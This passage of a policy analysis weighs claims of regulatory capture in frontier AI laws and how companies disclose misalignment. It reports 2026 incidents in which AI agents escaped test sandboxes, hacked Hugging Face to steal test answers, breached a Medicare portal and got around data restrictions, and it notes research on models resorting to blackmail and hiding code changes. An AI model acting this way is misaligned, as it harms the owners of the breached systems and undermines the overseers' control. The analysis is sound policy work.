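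New York borrowed these two classes of developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Its original law might have burdened the leading developers' rivals more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the definition of a large developer used to depend on computing, not revenue. According to the National Law Review, writing before the amendment, the law also covered models made by distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up with the leaders, so the law could have applied to the competitors they had most reason to fear. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops distillation from the definition and exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

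Under either state's law, a start-up that builds an application on another company's model has no duties, and neither does a company that trains only small models. It is unclear whether the laws cover a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because they count the computing operations used in the original training run as well as in later changes. Even if the firm is covered, it has only the lighter duties. The heavier ones fall on companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are mostly one another's competitors.

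California's changes to SB 53 during drafting also count against the idea that it was designed to keep rivals out. A State Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators then raised it to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and excluded models below the computing threshold. A later analysis for the Assembly says they did this to address opponents' concerns. An incumbent using the bill against smaller competitors would have wanted the revenue threshold kept low, while one that only wanted a weaker law would have welcomed all of these changes.

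The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. The R Street Institute argues that safety rules burden smaller firms disproportionately but offers no estimate for any of these laws. New York's penalties give some idea of scale. They are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Compliance could cost more than the fines. But training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations, so sums of this size would not decide who can build one.

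Thresholds can also go out of date. Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of firms that may be unable to comply. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed 10²⁶ operations, though the revenue test in California and New York would still exempt small developers from the heavier duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust them by regulation.

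The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds and would require that official to review them at least every two years, according to PolicyRisk. The bill would also create a class of "very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, another federal draft, sets a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers.

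### Developers who release their models' weights

A revenue threshold does little to help a large developer that releases its model's weights for free. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a frontier developer might owe the public, and observes that such monitoring is often infeasible for open models. Other safeguards can't be guaranteed, because anyone with the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power.

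A duty to control models after release would therefore burden open developers far more than closed ones. A company that runs its model on its own servers can already monitor requests and cut off users, so the duty would add little to its costs. An open-weight developer could comply only if it stopped releasing weights. In Salop and Scheffman's inequality, Δ*c* would be close to zero for the closed company, while its open rival's costs would become prohibitive.

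SB 1047 came closest to this. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models, including many modified copies, from enabling catastrophes. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down, but only for copies they controlled, so this requirement would have hindered open release less than a general duty of recall.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are milder still. Both count releasing weights for others to modify as deployment, so an open-weight developer has to publish the same reports as other developers. But the security measures developers must describe concern unreleased weights, and developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York to report an incident after learning of it. Neither law requires a developer to monitor other people's computers or recall a model.

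A control duty might still serve the public if released models could help people make biological weapons. Ball, who wants a voluntary system of private oversight, thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks in 2025, but says this could change.

The incumbents' interest in safety rules also depends on where open models are made. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, but enforcing it against the Chinese makers of Kimi K3 would be difficult. If only American developers obeyed a rule, it would raise the incumbents' costs without restraining one of their most dangerous competitors.

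### Licences, tests, disclosure and liability

Licensing could protect incumbents more than the other main kinds of safety rule. A regulator can refuse or delay a licence, and a newcomer earns nothing while it waits, whereas an established company can still sell its older models. The RAISE Act looks a little like licensing, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. However, the filing covers matters such as owners, addresses and contact details, and nobody has to judge the model safe before accepting the filing. Large developers also pay for the office that administers the law, in what the bill calls "pro rata shares". Shares based on revenue would be fairly neutral between them, while an equal split would burden the smallest of them most.

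Compulsory testing is mostly a fixed cost, so its effect on competition depends heavily on which developers must undergo it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside assessors review only "very large" developers. A $20 million review would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion revenue threshold. Requiring the same review of every developer would help the largest ones much more.

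Disclosure rules cost less to follow. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law accepts the reports that companies already issue with new models. Established firms therefore have to do little that is new. But rivals can also write such reports cheaply, so the rule gives established firms very little protection from competition.

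Liability, which makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, may even favour small firms. A start-up would go bankrupt before paying a billion dollars in damages, so the threat of owing that much deters it less than it deters Google. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay. Mandatory insurance would reduce small firms' advantage, because they would have to pay premiums in advance. Liability could also lead cautious customers to choose suppliers that can afford to compensate them.

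Some opponents of these laws would rather regulate particular uses of AI than the companies that train models. That approach can also favour large developers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology for a use such as medicine. The two agree how to divide the revenue, then the developer invests in the technology, and then the specialist improves it. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The final product may be less safe than it would be with no rule.

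Laufer and colleagues show that in many cases the developer is also better off, because it can take profit from the specialist. Suitable minimum safety standards for both companies can leave both better off. The basic model has only one general-purpose developer, and competition among several would limit how much profit they could take. Still, a law that exempts frontier companies altogether can shift costs onto the smaller businesses that depend on them.

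### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Good evidence on market concentration comes from another technology law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

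A week after enforcement began, sites were using about 15% fewer vendors and tended to keep the big ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of vendors' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google's. When the researchers excluded Google and Facebook, concentration fell 6% instead of rising.

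Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, when overall concentration was back to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before. The researchers trust their short-run figures more than these later ones, because vendor use was already growing and they had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less afraid of the law. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether the large vendors used their bigger share to charge more.

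The study is better evidence that AI rules can favour large firms than of how large the effect would be. The GDPR applied to small vendors as well as large ones, while small developers are exempt from the heavier duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The average website had more than 14 vendors and could easily drop a few, and the vendor market was far less concentrated than frontier AI. Google and Facebook were also prominent targets of privacy regulators, so their gain isn't evidence that they had captured the law.

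Safety rules might still favor large developers despite the exemptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large vendors partly because these vendors seem better at complying, which reduces legal risk. A bank choosing an AI supplier could likewise prefer a company with a full published safety framework to one that the law excuses from writing one. A small developer might then publish a framework voluntarily and bear the cost anyway.

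### Metcalf's warning and a reply

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. He describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Dickinson cites him for three features that make the industry vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who can't keep up have to rely on the companies' advice, and entrepreneurs who might compete with those companies in five years have no lobbyists yet.

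This is a reason to watch the drafting of safety laws closely, whatever company leaders believe about the risk. The strength of that reason depends partly on how secure the leading firms already are from competition.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that large developers are not very secure from competition. Goldstein and Salib are both affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. The paper responds to legal scholars who fear that AI will become a monopoly without intervention, rather than to Metcalf, but it bears on his point about resources. Training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later costs a fraction as much, because algorithms keep improving and each further gain at the frontier takes disproportionately more computing. User data also matters less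 than it did, since developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems in virtual environments, so a large user base is less of an advantage than it was for social networks.

The R Street Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. It reports that the quality-adjusted price of AI models has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and argues that this pressure drives incumbents to seek protection from the state. The two positions are compatible. Strong competition gives the leading companies more reason to want a barrier to entry, but the barrier would protect them only if it stopped competitors who are six months behind.

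SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would not stop followers from competing with the leading companies. A follower with modest revenue has to file a few reports, and one that releases its model weights can keep doing so. But Metcalf's concern about information still applies, because California will reconsider its definitions every year with advice from industry, among others. A lower revenue threshold, a distillation clause or a duty to control released models would each protect the leading companies more than anything now in the law.

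## The claim that companies play down misalignment to avoid oversight

Lawmakers depend on frontier AI companies for much of what they know about AI. Some critics argue that the companies abuse that dependence by making misalignment look like a smaller problem than they believe it is. They call this corrosive capture, meaning that an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation.

They have a reason for singling out misalignment. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the developer can blame the criminal. When a model breaks into a server that nobody asked it to attack, there is only the developer to blame, and the obvious remedy is for someone else to supervise its work. So the argument runs:

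1. Companies have evidence or beliefs about misalignment that would alarm officials.
2. Candour would bring costly duties on their own systems.
3. They therefore prefer to talk about misuse, rivalry with China or the benefits of AI.
4. This lowers the pressure to regulate.

### What the companies know

Some people inside the companies are alarmed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it".

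The companies also have evidence of misalignment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. Instead of solving the tasks, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, to steal the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report that OpenAI later published showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

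But Hubinger was not keeping his concerns secret, since he was publicly endorsing a resignation post by his colleague Jacob Coxon that drew more than 110 million views. Nor could OpenAI have hidden the Hugging Face attack before noticing it. People familiar with the investigation said that the company did not notice the attack until well after it was over and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The downplaying account requires company leaders who are more worried about misalignment than they admit, and neither the posts nor the incidents show that any leader is.

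### What candour would cost

Under current American law, a company that discloses misalignment faces few legal consequences. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

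Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. The agents evaded restrictions but may not have tried to hide what they were doing. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so it is hard to show a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach, and a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

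The main harm to a company that disclosed misalignment would come from how governments responded. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They also want states to collect information about models that companies use only internally, and to give agencies investigative powers. Such rules would apply to a developer's most valuable work before it went on sale.

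Silence is risky as well, because outsiders may find out. Let *D* be the cost of the duties that disclosure would bring, *q* the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and *L* the extra penalty for having kept quiet. A company that discloses pays *D*. One that keeps quiet pays *D* + *L* with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing. So silence pays only if

(1 − *q*)*D* > *qL*.

If *q* is one half, hiding an incident saves the company money only if the duties cost more than the penalty. For a break-in, *q* may be high, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police. For an agent that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, *q* could be close to zero. A dishonest company would have most to gain from silence in such cases, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

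### What the companies talk about instead

Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts in January and February 2024 give some idea of what companies were then telling lawmakers. Each expert saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management, which means selectively releasing or withholding facts, in 9.

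According to the experts, companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and presented safety and innovation as a choice between one and the other. Some companies hosted workshops about which harms deserved attention. A trade association spent $25 million advertising good uses of AI.

The experts feared that all this would lead to weak legal requirements, exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, or duties that fell on the businesses using a model instead of its developer. Using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. In one, the expert said AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet commercialized their products, a reason that no longer applies. In another, the expert thought such barriers were irrelevant to companies that could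 afford "billion-dollar training runs".

This is good evidence that informed people feared corrosive capture, but much weaker evidence for the downplaying account. When Wei and colleagues asked for examples of information management, the experts mentioned undisclosed details of GPT-4, the contents of training data and the working conditions of people who label data, none of which is about misalignment. Most of the experts also did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. However, companies had less to hide when the experts spoke, which was more than two years before the Hugging Face breach.

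The argument about China has been influential. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing the safety rules that slow its AI developers. He thinks many policymakers have embraced this belief since 2022, and that it is mistaken. But governments have their own reasons to worry about China, and an executive who invokes the rivalry may be sincere. The talk of China supports the downplaying account only if it replaces warnings about misalignment that the executive would otherwise have given.

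Warning about misuse is a poor way to distract officials from regulating AI. An official who hears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid is unlikely to want less oversight. The American government cited security concerns when it imposed its harshest restrictions on new models in June 2026. A company trying to avoid oversight would do better to talk about medical breakthroughs.

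### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also use safety research to resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) starts from a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing services were designing software to get around copyright law. Wu separated mechanisms of avoidance, which make an existing law easier to escape, from mechanisms of change, which secure a more favourable law in future. He saw mechanisms of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that AI technology can serve both purposes.

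Their clearest case of avoidance is Google's 2021 response to a European consultation on the AI Act. Google wanted the act to prioritize techniques that protect privacy by keeping data from developers. It added that these techniques would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft. They may also prevent a regulator from inspecting the data.

The claim's main example of a mechanism of change is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. They describe evaluations as rigorous when defending these voluntary commitments, but describe the same science as immature when a government proposes binding rules. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023 and urged the government to help improve them. The next year, Amodei wrote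 of California's SB 1047 that the nascent state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge compare companies' voluntary testing to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a wild one. They argue that voluntary testing takes the place of regulation, and that each new research grant or partnership with a government institute makes the voluntary system look more credible. They also think that presenting alignment techniques as automatic obscures the human labour behind them and makes it harder to say who is liable when a system goes wrong.

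Yew and Judge describe what safety research does for companies, whatever the companies' motives, and do not claim that the techniques fail. A company could also make both statements about evaluations honestly, because a test may be good enough to guide its own precautions and still too crude to write into law. Calling the science "nascent" is also an odd way to reassure a legislator, because the company is conceding that nobody can yet measure the danger well. But a company could repeat the argument every year, since the argument doesn't specify how to tell when the science is ready.

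Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Marc Andreessen's lobbyists spread his false claim that researchers had "resolved" interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on inside a model. This claim understates the danger of misalignment, because developers who could read a model's internal workings would find it much easier to catch one that was deceiving them. But Andreessen is an investor and doesn't run a frontier AI company.

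### Whether reassurance keeps rules away

Officials seem to respond to evidence of danger, which suggests that withholding it could delay regulation. In spring 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that about a month later the administration was considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, which led to a taskforce and a review by government agencies. The break-in also gave ministers another argument for the AI safety law they hope to introduce in 2027.

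The same events show that reassurance is weak protection against regulation, since pre-release review was revived in Washington in a single spring despite years of talk about innovation and China. The American debate over that review was largely about what powerful models could do, which is as much a worry about misuse as about misalignment. This part of the argument holds only if the companies are withholding something about misalignment that would change officials' minds. The best place to look for that is in how they have handled their own incidents.

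### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report, but Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had informed the federal government. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, notes that the company had not disclosed the hijacking.

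Less than two weeks after that, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

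In the best-documented case, from June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in parliament.

| Period, Australian time | Length | Who knew |
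|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and the agency that ran the portal, but not the prime minister's office |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). But for most of that time OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. After the Hugging Face incident, it began reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs, and found the breach that way. Only the 29 days or so between the discovery and the warning could be concealment. That is nearly twice the 15 days that California allows for incidents its law covers, and far more than New York's 72 hours.

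The way OpenAI gave the warning looks worse than the delay. It emailed an inbox for public cybersecurity tips, which staff checked once a day. It reported a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". A hurried reader might have thought that OpenAI was reporting a flaw in somebody else's website, rather than a breach by its own agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that Sam Altman met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month and did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

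Still, the email told the agency that the model had read internal files and written a test file to the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency evidently hadn't noticed the intrusion, since its staff spent days confirming that the flaw existed. A company intent on hiding the breach could have said nothing and had a fair chance of not being caught. By mid-September the government's own staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

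Ordinary caution explains this case better than concealment. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A company that may have broken into a government computer has legal reasons to be sure of its facts first. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Albanese then called it constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

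OpenAI's later openness is impressive but not wholly voluntary. Its September disclosures came after other people had already revealed two incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, promised immediate incident reporting at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* quotes a consultant who complained that such commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them".

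Anthropic has been quicker to publish, but has also chosen its words carefully. It reported its first such incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. A follow-up in September covered four models that had reached the open internet during security tests. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but was online "due to a misconfiguration".

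The configuration may be to blame, although that explanation is also convenient for Anthropic because it makes the incident sound like an engineering fault. A model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target in a simulation is doing roughly what its developers wanted, so the incident is much weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's agents breaking out of their test environment to steal answers.

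Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is harder to explain this way. Among other things, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as "minimal" and the behaviour as much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier.

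That wording is reassuring, but readers can't check it because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It withheld the names at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified every agency concerned. The people with the power to regulate Anthropic heard about the incidents from the company itself, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the downplaying account were right.

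These disclosures mostly involve intrusions into outside websites, whose owners might have discovered them anyway. They are therefore much weaker evidence of how candid the companies are when a model misbehaves without touching anyone else's computer.

### Publishing evidence and asking for rules

The companies have, however, published a good deal about that kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, included a detailed assessment of misalignment risks for the first time. Anthropic's researchers have also tested frontier models in invented scenarios, where some resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. Its later case studies describe agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript. Outsiders could not have discovered most of this, so a company that wanted to hide misalignment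 had no need to look for it or publish the results.

Critics reply that publishing research is not the same as telling lawmakers that the findings warrant binding rules, and that few legislators read system cards. They argue that a company can describe a deceptive model in a technical appendix, then send lobbyists who talk only about jobs and China, and nobody could accuse it of hiding anything. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government safety testing in 2024, while much of the industry fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

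The reply has some merit, because regulation depends on what officials hear and understand. A company that is frank in its research but reassuring in private meetings would be understating the risk to the people who regulate it. But to show that a company did this, critics would have to compare what it told each audience, not just point to an obscure research paper.

A company that reports its evidence to lawmakers in full and then opposes a particular law isn't downplaying the risk. Someone who is very worried about misalignment can honestly think that a bad law would make things worse. Weakening a bill to protect profits could be corrosive capture even if the company never understated the risk. Anthropic, which publishes much of this research, publicly supported SB 53, so the critics' reply fits it less well than it fits a company that publishes similar findings and opposes every binding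 rule.

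## Explanations that involve no capture

Both capture accounts assume that companies talk about risk to influence regulators. But companies also talk to customers, investors, employees and one another, and sometimes their leaders may just be saying what they think. Companies could therefore warn loudly about AI's risks, or stay silent about them for long periods, even in a country whose government had no plans to regulate AI.

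### Honest belief and convenient belief

According to the sincere-belief account, companies say roughly what their leaders believe about risk, whatever their interests. Altman's early remarks support this account. In June 2015, when he was co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI and capitalism. He would probably have spoken more solemnly if he had been preparing a campaign for protective rules.

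The journalist also asked an employee at one of the leading companies whether the founders took extinction seriously. The employee had discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and thought the concern was usually genuine. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed insider and people tend to think well of their colleagues, but both capture accounts offer even less evidence about what leaders say in private.

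Company leaders who play down AI risk may also believe what they say. When Mark Zuckerberg first met Elon Musk in 2014, he wanted to persuade Musk to stop talking about AI wiping out humanity. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook were going to do harm. That motive fits the downplaying account, but Zuckerberg probably also believed that Musk was wrong. In 2016 he said publicly that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and there is no sign that he privately thought otherwise.

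Self-interest may also shape what AI companies' leaders sincerely believe. People who have staked their careers on a technology may read ambiguous evidence about it generously without noticing. Executives who decide that AI is too dangerous to build also tend to resign, leaving those who think they can manage the danger. A company can therefore end up with leaders who are honest but mistaken in ways that suit its interests.

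In the earlier notation, where *s* is the risk a company states, *b* the risk its leaders believe in and *t* the true risk, a self-serving believer has no gap between *s* and *b*. The company's interest affects *b* − *t*, the difference that otherwise looks like honest error. The bias can go either way, because a leader benefits from thinking that the danger is manageable and also from thinking that it is so great that only his own careful company should handle it.

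It is hard to tell from Altman's later statements whether he honestly changed his mind, changed it because that was convenient, or deliberately downplayed the risks, since he would have said the same things in each case. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and the only drawback he specified in a long blog post the following September was disruption to jobs. The Obsolete Newsletter attributes the change mainly to new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that his views may have changed. A reader commented that his behaviour was entirely consistent with hyping extinction to get funding and then dropping the subject once safety became expensive. The journalist replied that Altman probably did believe what he said in 2015, since *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential book on the danger, had come out the year before.

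A leader who sincerely holds a convenient belief doesn't knowingly push policy away from the public interest, so he doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. But the public may be no better off, because he will lobby as hard as a cynic and more persuasively, and questioning him under oath would reveal nothing.

### Why companies might want a rule that binds everyone

Leaders who sincerely believe AI might kill everyone may keep building it because they fear rivals will do so anyway, but that fear does not explain why they also ask for regulation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an economic model in which it is rational to do both. The firms in the model are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources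 between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The firms expect an enormous reward for being first, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whichever one caused it.

In this model, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. A firm with no rivals loses only time by slowing down, but if one firm in ten slows down, it probably loses the prize, and the danger from the other nine remains. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose abstract appears in *A model of AI development*, extra teams and extra hostility between them can each increase the danger.

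Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda argues that others are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it stayed out, so it might as well try to win.

As an invented example, suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and four firms are already racing with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A fifth firm that stays out can expect to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 13.6. Its expected loss falls to 18.4, so it joins. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but no firm can stop the race alone.

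In this model, even a selfish company has a reason to want regulation that has nothing to do with hurting competitors. It likes a rule that holds every company back, itself included, because it can then be cautious without falling behind, whereas a company that wants to raise its rivals' costs likes a rule that burdens them more. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may back common rules for this reason, and not only out of concern for the public. Such backing need not be an attempt at capture either.

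*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through an example with three laboratories. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. The slower pace would maximise the laboratories' combined payoff even though the calculation leaves out losses to everyone else, so they would be choosing it for their own benefit.

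In the same example, making each laboratory safer without slowing it down lowers the risk much less. If all three had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so in the model it does nothing to slow the race. This is a problem for the collective-action explanation, because companies that badly wanted a common limit on speed had an opportunity to ask for one and signed an agreement without it. They may not have been able to get one, but the explanation would be stronger if they had visibly tried.

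Economists also disagree about how much one company could achieve on its own. According to the Harris School article, if a company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that they slow down only partly, and that their response depends on how the prize works. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the potential catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it enters every player's calculation equally and cancels out. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger does affect behaviour. If it is low, racing is stable, and two evenly matched firms cannot sustain joint restraint permanently.

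If the danger does affect how rivals behave, a leader who wants a slower race has a reason to convince them that it is high. He could even exaggerate it. That would look just like what the inflation account describes, even though he was trying to influence other chief executives, not Congress.

The same models undermine the assumption, behind the charge of entry-barrier capture, that the public loses whenever a rule leaves fewer competitors. The public usually does lose, because competition lowers prices and improves products. But if every additional company in the race makes catastrophe more likely, a rule that kept some out could benefit the public even if incumbents wrote it for profit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. They also find that giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more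 dangerous when there are many, so limiting computing power in a concentrated industry could make AGI more dangerous.

These arguments need careful treatment because they serve incumbents' interests. They hold only if there is a real chance of catastrophe, and the models don't always favour incumbents. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious, publicly funded developer, which a company hoping for a monopoly is unlikely to welcome. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings about capabilities at once, because nobody can then get ahead. This supports openness, though Gan cautions that real releases come late and incomplete and that foreign competitors read them too.

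### Fear as marketing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first.

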